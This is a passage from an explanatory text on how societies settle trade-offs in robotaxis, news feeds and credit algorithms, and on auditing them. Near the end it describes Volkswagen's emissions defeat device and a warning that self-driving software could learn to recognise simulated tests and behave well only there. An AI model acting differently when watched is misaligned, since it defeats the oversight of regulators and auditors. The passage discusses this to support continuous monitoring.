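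Economists have studied the same problem in jobs that involve several tasks. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong reward for the task an employer can measure may draw effort away from the tasks it can't. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay by test results. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this to software. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may be better. A news feed's designers could give comments a low weight for the same reason.

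Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest rewarding an algorithm for broader results its owner cares about, such as advertising revenue or good publicity. This would discourage mistakes that hurt the company. It would do much less to reduce externalities, because a fleet operator loses little when another driver waits an hour for a charger.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main comparison is between an objective function and a contract. A *complete contingent contract* would specify what follows from every action in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't imagine every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify everything. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop.

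An objective function has similar gaps, but the software carries on, giving no weight to whatever the designers left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same written instructions would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would blame her and might make her pay. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract that the robot's reward lacks.

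The robotaxis outside Chuck Hudson's house illustrate a missing implied term. They may not have broken any parking rule, and software that searches for free kerb space can keep sending them to a convenient spot. A human chauffeur who waited there every day would probably have noticed the neighbours' annoyance.

Designers can't fix this by listing the norms in advance. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, and unacceptable again if the patients considered the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want software that predicts what a community would condemn in a given situation and counts that against an action. Language models have made this more plausible since 2018, because they can often describe how people would judge a situation. But cyclists and drivers may condemn different things. A prediction also lacks the authority of a court,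 which hears both sides and can be overruled on appeal.

A more practical reply is that law and custom still bind the software's operator, even though they don't bind the software. The California DMV filled a gap this way when it barred Waymo from freeways. Such fixes can be slow, and that one came months after the first incidents. They also depend on somebody noticing the harm, which is easy when a car is among traffic cones but harder when a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, who may never learn that the refusal was a mistake.

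Some gaps are deliberate. Two companies may leave a question open because they expect to know more later and would rather negotiate then. A society could do the same with a new kind of fleet, as long as it kept the power to reopen the agreement.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing why. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases *incompletely theorized agreements* and argued that courts depend on them, since judges often support the same verdict for different reasons. Similarly, one person might support the German rule on how much room drivers must leave a cyclist in order to share risk more equally, and another in order to reduce injuries overall.

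A formula can disturb such an agreement. The Munich planner's first two terms are average risk and the average gap between people's risks. Suppose one resident gives the gap 0.5 times the weight of average risk, and another gives it 1.5 times. A new road layout adds position E, with a risk of 2 for the passenger, 4.3 for the cyclist and 2 for the oncoming driver. The table shows the weighted sum of the two terms for each position, and the lowest is best.

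| Position | First resident (weight 0.5) | Second resident (weight 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 7.67 |
| B | 3.67 | 4.33 |
| C | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| D | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| E (new) | 3.53 | 5.07 |

Both residents chose B from the original four positions, so they could have agreed on it without discussing equality. If they had been required to write down a weight for equality, they would have found that they disagreed, but that disagreement matters only once E is available.

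The argument for making weights explicit is that a system has weights even when nobody states them, and a cyclist can't object to a weight she doesn't know about. Writing the weights down also reveals inconsistencies.

Sunstein argued, however, that leaving deep principles unstated lets people live together and show respect for each other's convictions. It also lets the law change gradually as people's views change. Two residents who would have accepted position B might accept no position after a long quarrel about the value of equality. Published weights can also help people game a system. But Sunstein thought it was sometimes better to state the principles, because people can agree on an unjust practice and need a deeper argument to challenge it.

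The case for being explicit is stronger for results than for reasons. A city can publish how a fleet passes cyclists, and a lender can publish how many good borrowers it probably refuses, without anyone endorsing a theory of justice. Engineers could then look for several sets of weights that reproduce all the agreed cases. If those sets gave different results for a new case, as they do for position E, the engineers would know that the agreement didn't cover it and could ask again. This would be a different use of Wang's method, in which each set of weights represents a different reason to accept the same practice. It would need enough agreed cases to narrow the weights, and a car would still need a default for when there is no time to ask.

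### Lost context

Computer scientists often separate a problem from its surroundings so that one solution will work in many places. Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this can leave out what makes an outcome fair or unfair. They described five *abstraction traps*, shown here with examples from fleets and credit.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
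|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling too little of the system that produces the outcome | A lender tests its credit score for fairness but not the interest rates its staff then offer |
| Portability | Reusing a solution where conditions differ | A city relies on the fleet size that worked in a simulation of another city |
| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of a social concept | A lender equalizes its error rates but gives refused applicants no explanation |
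| Ripple effect | Ignoring how people respond to the system | Drivers become more aggressive around overcautious robotaxis |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be technical | A city adjusts a fleet's weights when it needs a better bus service |

One reply is that people lose context too. The dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue knew their city, but they were often too busy to consider who needed the food most. Researchers can also add some of the missing context to a model, for example by simulating drivers who change their routes when a fleet arrives. This helps with framing and ripple effects but not with solutionism, because adding detail to a model of the fleet doesn't add alternatives such as buses. Somebody outside the project has to be able to ask whether the city needs the fleet.

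### A decision that stays open

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) proposes treating these choices as continuing political decisions. It starts from Chang's idea of parity, which concerns one person weighing her own options. A system's stakeholders have different interests and unequal power, so choosing between options that are on a par is political. On this view, developers can't discover the correct weight, because stakeholders have to decide it.

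Dobbe and colleagues identify four stages at which such choices arise, and developers may have to return to any of them as the system changes. For a credit model, they might look like this:

- Purpose: whom should the model serve, and who helps to define the problem?
- Information: may it use an applicant's college?
- Optimization: how much accuracy may the lender give up for a smaller gap, and how will it test the result?
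- Use: how can a refused applicant object, or go elsewhere?

At each stage, stakeholders would have a way to dissent, and developers would treat dissent as a sign that the design may need to change. If people still can't agree, abandoning the system should remain an option.

The last stage draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining). Someone who dislikes X's feed can close the app, but a cyclist can't avoid robotaxis without giving up the road, so voice matters more to her. Dobbe and colleagues want both to be available, but market pressure mostly reflects customers leaving, so it wouldn't reflect her concerns.

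Their proposal deals with several of the earlier difficulties. A city that expects to revise its agreement can replace a proxy that people have learned to game, or add a rule for a case it didn't foresee. But Dobbe and colleagues present a conceptual framework and don't test it on a working system. Constant revision would also make cars less predictable, and a lender can't rebuild its model after every complaint. Fixed review dates would help, with earlier reviews after a serious incident.

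Open channels also favour people with the time and confidence to use them. Hudson's calls seem to have moved the robotaxis to other people's streets. If the residents there complain too, their objections will conflict with his, and somebody will need the authority to decide where the cars wait.

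## Who may settle the trade-off

Waymo decides where its robotaxis wait, and Chuck Hudson got them off his street only because the company eventually listened to him. Passengers could decide instead, if Waymo let them pay extra for a car that waits in a depot. A public authority could also decide, by closing some streets to empty cars.

| Who decides | What entitles them | Who is left out | How a mistake gets corrected |
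|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It owns the system, and its customers accepted its terms | Anyone affected who isn't a customer | The company changes its mind, loses customers or loses a lawsuit |
| The user | The choice concerns their own life or money | Everyone else whom the choice affects | The user changes the setting |
| A public authority | Elections and the law | Outvoted minorities, children and people abroad | A new law, an appeal or an election |

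### The company

Companies know their systems best and can change them fastest. Only Waymo can test how many crashes its cars would avoid by driving slightly slower. It paused its freeway service months before California barred it from freeways. Facebook could stop counting one-character comments without waiting for legislation.

But the company also profits more from some answers than from others. Mark Zuckerberg did not want to launch a change that would reduce misinformation if it would also lower engagement by much, and Upstart rejected its monitor's standard partly because investors cared about accuracy. Expertise doesn't solve this problem, because Waymo can know how many crashes a slower car would prevent without knowing how much its passengers' time should count.

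Davood, one of the AI professionals interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality*, saw no conflict between ethics and profit, because nobody would use a model they couldn't trust. That is plausible when a fault harms the customers. But José Manjarrés, who waited an hour for a charger, was not a customer who could take his business elsewhere.

Competition could even make things worse for people outside the car. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) asks what will distinguish one brand from another once nobody drives, and whether buyers will get to choose the car's priorities. It predicts that a manufacturer that puts passengers' survival ahead of other people's will face legal trouble in most countries. In 2016 *Car and Driver* quoted a Mercedes-Benz safety manager as saying the car should save the people inside it. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, said the magazine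 had misquoted him and that programmers were not entitled to weigh human lives, though its engineers still had to decide how close its cars would drive to a cyclist.

A company can hand some decisions to an independent body. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts stay up, but it can only make recommendations on wider policy, and Meta keeps control of the ranking weights.

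### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys that asked a total of 1,928 Americans about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The scores in the table are medians on scales that run up to 100.

| Participants | Question | Result |
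|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a relative is riding with you? | 50 if it protects its passengers, 19 if it sacrifices them |
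| 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different algorithms? | The self-sacrificing one got 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every version |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy the car? | 59 without such a law, 21 with it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. People think everyone would be better off if cars minimized deaths, but each person would rather ride in one that protects them. Regulation is the usual remedy, but the participants opposed it. It could also backfire by discouraging people from adopting safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a law about these dilemmas would prevent another 10 a year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take 100 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay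 had allowed.

The evidence for such a delay is weak. The participants, who earned 25 cents each, were not a representative sample, and they were imagining buying a car that was not yet on sale. People now ride in Waymo's cars every day, presumably without asking what the car would do in such a case. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that opinion on a new issue might not last, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The gap between what people approve of and what they would choose for themselves is better supported, because it appeared in several surveys with different questions.

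### A setting for the passenger

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger decide, using a knob that runs from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the passenger. The manufacturer would only have to provide the knob and ensure that the car followed its setting. This would take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest in it, but the passenger also has an interest in the outcome.

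The cyclist example shows what could go wrong. Suppose passengers can choose only position A, which is safest for them, or position C, which has the lowest total risk. Suppose also that everyone spends equal time as a passenger, a cyclist and an oncoming driver. Your setting applies when you are the passenger, and other people's settings apply otherwise. The table shows your total risk from one encounter in each role.

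| | Others choose A | Others choose C |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 8 | 6.5 |
| You choose C | 9 | 7.5 |

Whatever the others do, choosing A lowers your risk by 1. But if everyone chooses A, everyone has a risk of 8, compared with 7.5 if everyone chooses C. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule requiring C would make everyone safer. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) reports the same argument for a mandatory setting that minimizes harm. The argument is stronger for a child who cycles to school and never rides in a robotaxi. She can't choose a setting, and her risk is 6 if the passengers choose A and 5 if they choose C.

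Lin (2014) opposed adjustable ethics settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, before the term "ethical knob" was in use. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and argues for having none. Having no settings might work for rare emergencies, in which the car could just brake, but it can't work for passing a cyclist, because the car has to take some position on the road.

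Passengers can still control other things. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, describes an invented passenger who is late for a train and selects "fastest route". The car slows near a school and passes some cyclists carefully, and the passenger misses the train by three minutes. The setting had changed the car's route but not its safety margins, so the passenger called it misleading. A clearer label would have helped, but it is sensible to let passengers choose the route and not the safety margins, since a slow route mostly affects the passenger, while much of the risk from a smaller safety margin falls on other people. The choice of route can still affect others, such as residents whose homes are on the fastest one.

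### A choice of rankings

Individual choice suits news feeds better, because someone who picks a calmer feed gets most of the benefit. European law already requires large platforms to offer a version without profiling, but the platform designs both versions. In 2020 a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed *middleware*, independent services that would rank posts for users. You could keep your Facebook account and have a newspaper, a university or a church decide what comes first. Since 2023 Bluesky, a smaller network, has let users choose feeds built by outsiders.

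Middleware would make it easier to correct a mistake. Leaving a platform means losing the audience one has built there, and Sanders and Schneier (2025) say in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that this has locked many users in. A user who switched ranking services would keep their account and followers. The legal scholar Daphne Keller supports middleware but has pointed out practical problems. It isn't clear who would pay these services, or how they could rank posts by a user's friends without seeing information those friends never agreed to share.

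A more basic limit is that feeds affect people who don't use them. A user who chooses a ranking full of angry partisan posts votes in the same elections as everyone else. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the posts that dropped out of the feed were mostly from the other political side. The European option therefore gives users some protection against profiling, but neither it nor a choice among many competing services can settle how much a platform owes to public debate.

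In lending too, one person's choice can affect others. Suppose 100 applicants look the same to a lender that breaks even when 80% repay. Of these, 85 have good rent records and repay at a rate of 90%, and the other 15 repay at 40%. The overall rate is 82.5%, so the lender approves them all. If applicants may choose to share their rent records, the 85 will share theirs. The other 15 can keep theirs private, but the lender will count that against them and refuse them all, including the six who would have repaid.

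### Legislatures, regulators and courts

Public authorities can protect people who never chose to take part. An elected legislature has the strongest claim to do so, and its statutes bind every company. But legislatures are slow and often leave the hardest questions unresolved. Germany appointed its ethics commission in 2016, but its law on autonomous driving took effect only in 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, still describes the law's approach to moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation". Sanders and Schneier complain that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, nearly ten years after Europe adopted one.

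A regulator can set a more precise standard than a legislature and revise it without a vote in parliament. Its staff can also read crash reports or test a credit model, which few legislators could do. But a regulator has only the powers a statute gives it, so an agency responsible for road safety may have no say over traffic in residential streets. It can also reverse a protection as easily as it introduced it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its credit rules, although most of the comments it received, which were not binding, opposed the change.

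Courts decide one dispute at a time, after hearing both sides. In negligence cases, this can mean judging an exchange rate. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a software fix costs a robotaxi company $2 million and would cut the chance of killing a road worker this year from 30% to 10%. If a court valued a death at the transport department's $14.2 million, the fix would be worth $2.84 million, and omitting it would be negligent. (Courts rarely do the sum so explicitly, and compensation for a death usually follows other rules.)

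One ruling can also change how other companies behave. Sanders and Schneier mention Air Canada, which had to honour a promise its customer service chatbot had made, and note that insurers have started to cover this kind of liability. In the Netherlands, a court ordered Meta to give users a lasting choice of feed.

But a court acts only if somebody sues, usually after the harm is done. A good borrower whom a lender refuses may never know she has a case. The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that courts are also bad at problems where each change affects many other people. A judge who ordered the robotaxis off Hudson's street would not hear from residents of the next street, where the cars would go instead, while a city council could consult residents of both streets.

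### Public opinion and expertise

A public authority that is given a decision must work out how far to follow public opinion. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that public opinion was a poor guide to policies that require expertise. It "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle", he wrote in a passage that Rahwan quotes. Nobody can be well informed about every policy, and even a doctor is a layperson on monetary policy. Lippmann thought the public's role was to check the use of power, relying on experts and journalists who disagree with each other in terms that people can follow.

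Rahwan largely agrees, but says Lippmann overlooked the public's role in shaping moral values. Experts can influence those values with facts, such as the benefits of exercise, but can't dictate them. Rahwan expects the public to influence algorithms about as often as it influences laws, without voting on each decision a car makes.

The speed-limit example suggests how to divide the work. Experts can estimate that moving from the middle limit to the low one adds 1,200,000 hours of travel for each death averted, but they have no special authority to say whether that is too much. The two tasks aren't fully separate, because experts also choose what to count. A deliberative panel can question such choices, which survey respondents can rarely do.

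Rahwan's reply also leaves open which of the public's views should count. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' study thought it right for a car to sacrifice its passenger but wrong for the law to require it. These views are compatible, since people often oppose enforcing what they consider right, but a legislator can't write both into a car's software.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Rahwan calls the result a social contract, but the cyclist never explicitly agreed to it. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff (2025) distinguish three kinds of consent in the classic theories. *Explicit consent* is a deliberate agreement, such as joining a political society or, for Rousseau, voting on its laws. Locke thought people give *tacit consent* by using a country's roads or holding property under its laws. *Hypothetical consent* is what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions.

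Explicit consent to a governance algorithm is rare. X's users accept its terms of service, but the terms give them no say in how much a reply should count, and people who don't use X haven't accepted even those terms. Tacit consent depends on being able to leave. The philosopher David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't freely leave his country, and compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Chung and Schiff make a similar objection about people who can't take part in society without using automated public services. A family that needs a mortgage can't easily avoid credit scores either.

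Hypothetical consent doesn't require that people be able to opt out. Rawls's original position is a test of hypothetical consent, and Leben's crash algorithm applies it to passengers and pedestrians. But Robert Nozick denied that an imagined agreement gives anyone permission to impose its terms, and Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Even if you would have sold me your bicycle for $100 yesterday, I'm not entitled to take it today and leave the money.

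The best defence is that the imagined agreement is meant to test whether a rule's reasons are good enough for each person who has to live under it, not to work as a promise. Rawls later developed this into the idea of *public reason*, which holds that political power is legitimate if those who use it can justify it to all citizens, as free and equal people, with reasons those citizens can reasonably accept.

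The invented lender shows that this test can rule out some choices. It refuses 300 good borrowers in group B and can truthfully tell each of them that it couldn't distinguish them from people who would default. A refused applicant may resent that reason but still recognize it as a reason. But if the lender knew that rent records would let it approve 270 of the 300 and earn more money, and never bothered to collect them, it would have no reason to give those 270.

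Public justification also has limits. Chung and Schiff note an objection from Jürgen Habermas that it requires open deliberation and reasons that people can examine, which is difficult when a private company runs an opaque system. It may also fail to narrow the options to one. Nobody could defend position D, which is worse than B for everyone, but there are respectable reasons for both B and C, so somebody still has to choose between them.

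"Social contract" is therefore more useful as a demand that those who run an algorithm justify it to the people affected and accept being overruled. The term is misleading if it suggests that people have already agreed. Tallent (2025) goes further in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, arguing that control by a few large technology companies threatens collective decision-making and that the contract should be renewed through public participation in choices about AI.

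Chung and Schiff take one requirement from each of five theorists:

- Hobbes: name an authority that is legally responsible for each system.
- Locke: make decisions reversible where they affect people's rights.
- Rousseau: let citizens help write the rules.
- Rawls: test the results for unfair gaps between groups, and correct them.
- Nozick: keep practical alternatives open to people who don't want to use the system.

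Their proposal mainly concerns public services, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The five requirements can also conflict, so a government that adopted them all would have to decide which to prioritize. Nozick rejected the idea that a fair process must produce a particular distribution, and would have objected to correcting a gap that arose without violating anyone's rights. Naming a responsible authority seems the easiest place to start, because people can't demand reasons for a decision or appeal it without knowing who made it.

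### Sharing out the decision

Different parties can settle different parts of the trade-off. For the robotaxi and the cyclist, a legislature could forbid cars to put their own passengers first, a regulator could set the minimum passing distance, and the company could choose among the remaining positions and publish its reasons. The passenger would choose the destination and perhaps the route. A court would hear the cyclist's claim if something went wrong. This division would give people outside the car a say in the decisions that endanger them and leave engineers the decisions that need frequent adjustment.

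The risk is that everyone waits for someone else to settle the trade-off, as the 44 AI professionals interviewed in *Method, Mind, and Morality* tended to do. They were not a sample of the public, but people like them build these systems. Diana, a manager, expected companies to recruit people from outside the field to make the trade-offs. Paul had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organization, but its members did not agree on any standard.

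Erik was an exception. When a government offered his company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, he blocked it and tried to persuade the government that the idea was bad. His company lost the work, but the government could still have asked another company.

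## Checking that a system keeps to the agreed trade-off

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). There was no crash. Nobody could have predicted this mistake by reading Waymo's source code, because it depended on a person's answer.

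Even when no person is involved, the code of many systems reveals little about how they behave. A machine-learning model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and the numbers come from the data it learned from. The invented lender's rule is to approve high scorers, but finding out that it refuses 45% of group B's good borrowers requires knowing who applies and who would repay. Outsiders often can't read the code because companies protect it as a trade secret, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) calls one of the central obstacles to accountability. Reading the code is still worthwhile where possible, since it may reveal that a model uses an applicant's college or that nobody included a term for other drivers' delay.

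### Measuring outcomes for each group

A behavioural audit measures what a system does to each group of stakeholders and compares the results with a range agreed in advance. The ranges in this table are invented.

| System | What the auditor measures | Agreed range |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleet | Share of passes that leave a cyclist less than 1.5 metres | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| News feed | Each party's share of the political posts shown | Within 5 percentage points of its share of seats |
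| Lender | Share of good borrowers refused in each group | A gap of at most 10 percentage points |

The invented lender would fail, because its gap is 33 points.

Auditors can observe real cases or create test cases. Rahwan suggests sending sample job applications to a hiring algorithm, or running a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it protects passengers at the expense of cyclists. Some audits don't need the company's help. He cites Latanya Sweeney's discovery that web searches for names common among African Americans showed advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

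Finding no violations is weak evidence of compliance unless an auditor has checked many cases. If the auditor watches 100 passes and none is too close, the true rate of overly close passes could still be as high as 3 in 100. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor would have to watch about 3,000 passes and find none that were too close.

### Which values does an allocation imply?

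A programme may put one group first because it values that group more or because that group benefits more from the programme. The reason can't be determined from outcomes alone. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a method for separating the two explanations.

Suppose a grant would raise one family's welfare by 10 points and another's by 4, and a charity gives both families the same priority. The charity is acting as if a point of welfare for the second family were worth 2.5 times as much as a point for the first.

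To do this for thousands of households, the researchers need a ranking (or a list of who was accepted), the households' characteristics, and an estimate of how much each household would gain, preferably from a randomized trial. The model gives each household a value:

value of helping a household = w × (b₁ × gain in outcome 1 + b₂ × gain in outcome 2 + … + a)

The household's weight, w, depends on characteristics such as its income. Each b is the value that the programme places on an outcome, and a is the value of giving the help regardless of its measured effects. Households with higher values tend to rank higher, with some random error. More exactly, the model fills the ranking from the top, and the probability that a particular household takes the next place is:

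e^(its value) / (sum of e^(value) over all households not yet placed)

A computer then finds the weights that make the actual ranking most probable.

Björkegren and colleagues applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme launched in 1997 that paid poor families about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family saw a doctor regularly. The government introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in 186 others in 2000, so researchers could compare the two groups. On average, the payments raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but had almost no effect on missed school. Consumption rose more among Indigenous families than among other families.

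The programme ranked families by a poverty score. The table shows two sets of weights, converted from the logarithms in the paper, for the 7,767 households in the main analysis. A weight of 1 means a household's welfare counts the same as that of an otherwise similar household without the characteristic.

| Characteristic | Weight if all households gained equally | Weight after allowing for different gains |
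|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The score put indigenous families well ahead of similar non-indigenous families, but by this estimate the programme valued their welfare about 16% less. Indigenous families gained so much from the money that a programme that valued everyone equally would have put them further ahead. After the government revised the score in 2003, it implied valuing their welfare about 6% more than other families'. When the researchers surveyed Mexican residents in 2023, the median answer implied about 7% more.

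The outcome weights are harder to interpret. About 55% of the programme's implied value came from giving the money at all, 45% from the rise in consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling, although official documents had emphasized both. Families decided how to use the money, so each b measures only how much more the programme valued an outcome than the families did. The low share for health and schooling therefore doesn't prove that officials neglected them.

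### What could mislead an auditor

The method needs a characteristic that affects how much a household gains but not how much the programme values that household. Björkegren and colleagues used the detailed mix of ages and sexes in each household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials favoured households with a particular mix, the model would attribute that preference to something else.

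Motives that the data don't record cause a similar problem. Suppose officials favour needy families, and needy families spend more of a grant on food. An auditor who can't measure need may conclude that the officials wanted to increase spending on food. And if the auditor leaves race out of the weights, racial bias may look like a preference about income.

The weights may not be what anyone intended, either. Officials built the score to predict poverty, before anyone had measured who would gain most. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe the weights as consistent with the policy, and suggest that officials who dislike the weights could change the policy.

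The 0.84 figure also depends on the researchers' choices. When they measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or used only the list of eligible families instead of the full ranking, the weight for indigenous families was above 1. It was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking implied. The safer conclusion is that the ranking exaggerated any favouritism, and that it is uncertain whether the programme valued indigenous families less.

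*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) proposes asking what social welfare function any prediction policy is optimizing. A lender chooses borrowers for the profit they bring, so an auditor would use the expected profit on each loan in place of the applicant's gain. Suppose the invented lender has limited money and requires at least an 84% chance of repayment from applicants in group A, but 88% from those in group B. The last loans it makes bring in $20 each in group A and $40 in group B, so it is treating a dollar from group A as worth two from group B. For a fleet, the auditor would estimate how much each route delays other drivers. If the cars take a route that saves a passenger one minute and delays others by eight minutes in total, but refuse one that saves a minute and delays others by twelve, they are weighting other people's time at between 1/12 and 1/8 of the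 passenger's. These delays are hard to estimate because each car's route changes the delays that all the other cars cause.

### Crash reports and school buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires American companies that make or operate automated cars to report serious crashes to the agency if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A crash is serious enough to report if, for example, it killed someone, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Since June 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly.

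The companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so the public can't calculate a crash rate without the companies' own figures. The companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer.

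The order also covers only crashes. Waymo had to report that one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the order doesn't require it to report a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. The evidence about school buses came from cameras the Austin school district had mounted on them. The district had recorded 23 violations by Waymos by late January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

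Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but it refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools are closed for part of that period, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

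Waymo also said it was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. It may be right, as the federal investigators found that only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January was a Waymo. Whether the company is meeting the agreed standard depends on what that standard is, which more camera footage can't settle. It could be meeting a standard of driving more safely than people do, but it clearly wasn't meeting a standard of never passing a stopped school bus.

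### Looking inside a news feed

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will make them or why it won't. The European Commission can also demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works.

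The Act also entitles researchers to public data, such as posts and counts of likes, if they are studying the risks that platforms pose to society. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data. This matters because public data doesn't record who saw a post. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

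In October 2025 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made it burdensome for researchers to get public data and often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta and TikTok could reply before any final decision. In December the Commission fined X, partly for similar obstacles. Both actions concerned whether outsiders can check a feed, a step that has to come before any finding about its ranking. Researchers without access can still recruit volunteers and record their feeds with a browser extension, as the experiments on polarization did, but they can study only people willing to install one.

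### Testing a lender

In a *matched test*, an auditor submits two applications that differ in one respect. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center tested Upstart this way, using a hypothetical applicant for a $30,000 five-year loan. The loan cost almost $3,500 more if the applicant had attended Howard University, a historically Black college, than if he had attended New York University. Upstart disputed the method, but the complaint led to the monitorship by Relman Colfax.

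Matched tests detect lenders that treat similar applications differently. The invented lender would pass, because it gives everyone with the same score the same answer. To find the gap in its refusals, an auditor needs a statistical test, which compares outcomes for whole groups of applicants. Usually only the lender and its regulators have the records needed for this test. The auditor may also have to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, because American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race except on mortgage applications.

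A regulator can check a lender's models in ways that an applicant with a refusal letter cannot. In its case against Earnest, settled in July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general's office was able to investigate the company's models and make it test them from then on.

### How checks fail

A system may behave well only while somebody is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and in 2015 the US government accused the company of installing a "defeat device".

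Rahwan warns that a self-driving car could do something similar. Its software might detect a simulation because the scenarios contain too many ethical dilemmas. A company wouldn't need to plan this, since a system that learns from test results may learn behavior that works only in tests. He therefore wants continuous monitoring in real conditions as well as certification. The cameras on Austin's buses happened to provide this kind of monitoring, because Waymo didn't choose when they recorded.

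Averages can also hide harm. Suppose a lender approves 60% of women and 40% of men in group A, and 40% of women and 60% of men in group B, with the same number of applicants in each of the four categories. The approval rate is 50% for both groups and for both sexes, but women in group B are approved much less often than women in group A. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018. Checking every combination only partly solves the problem, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 categories. Many will contain only a few people, and some will look mistreated by chance. An agreement can instead name the groups that an average is likely to miss, such as road crews.

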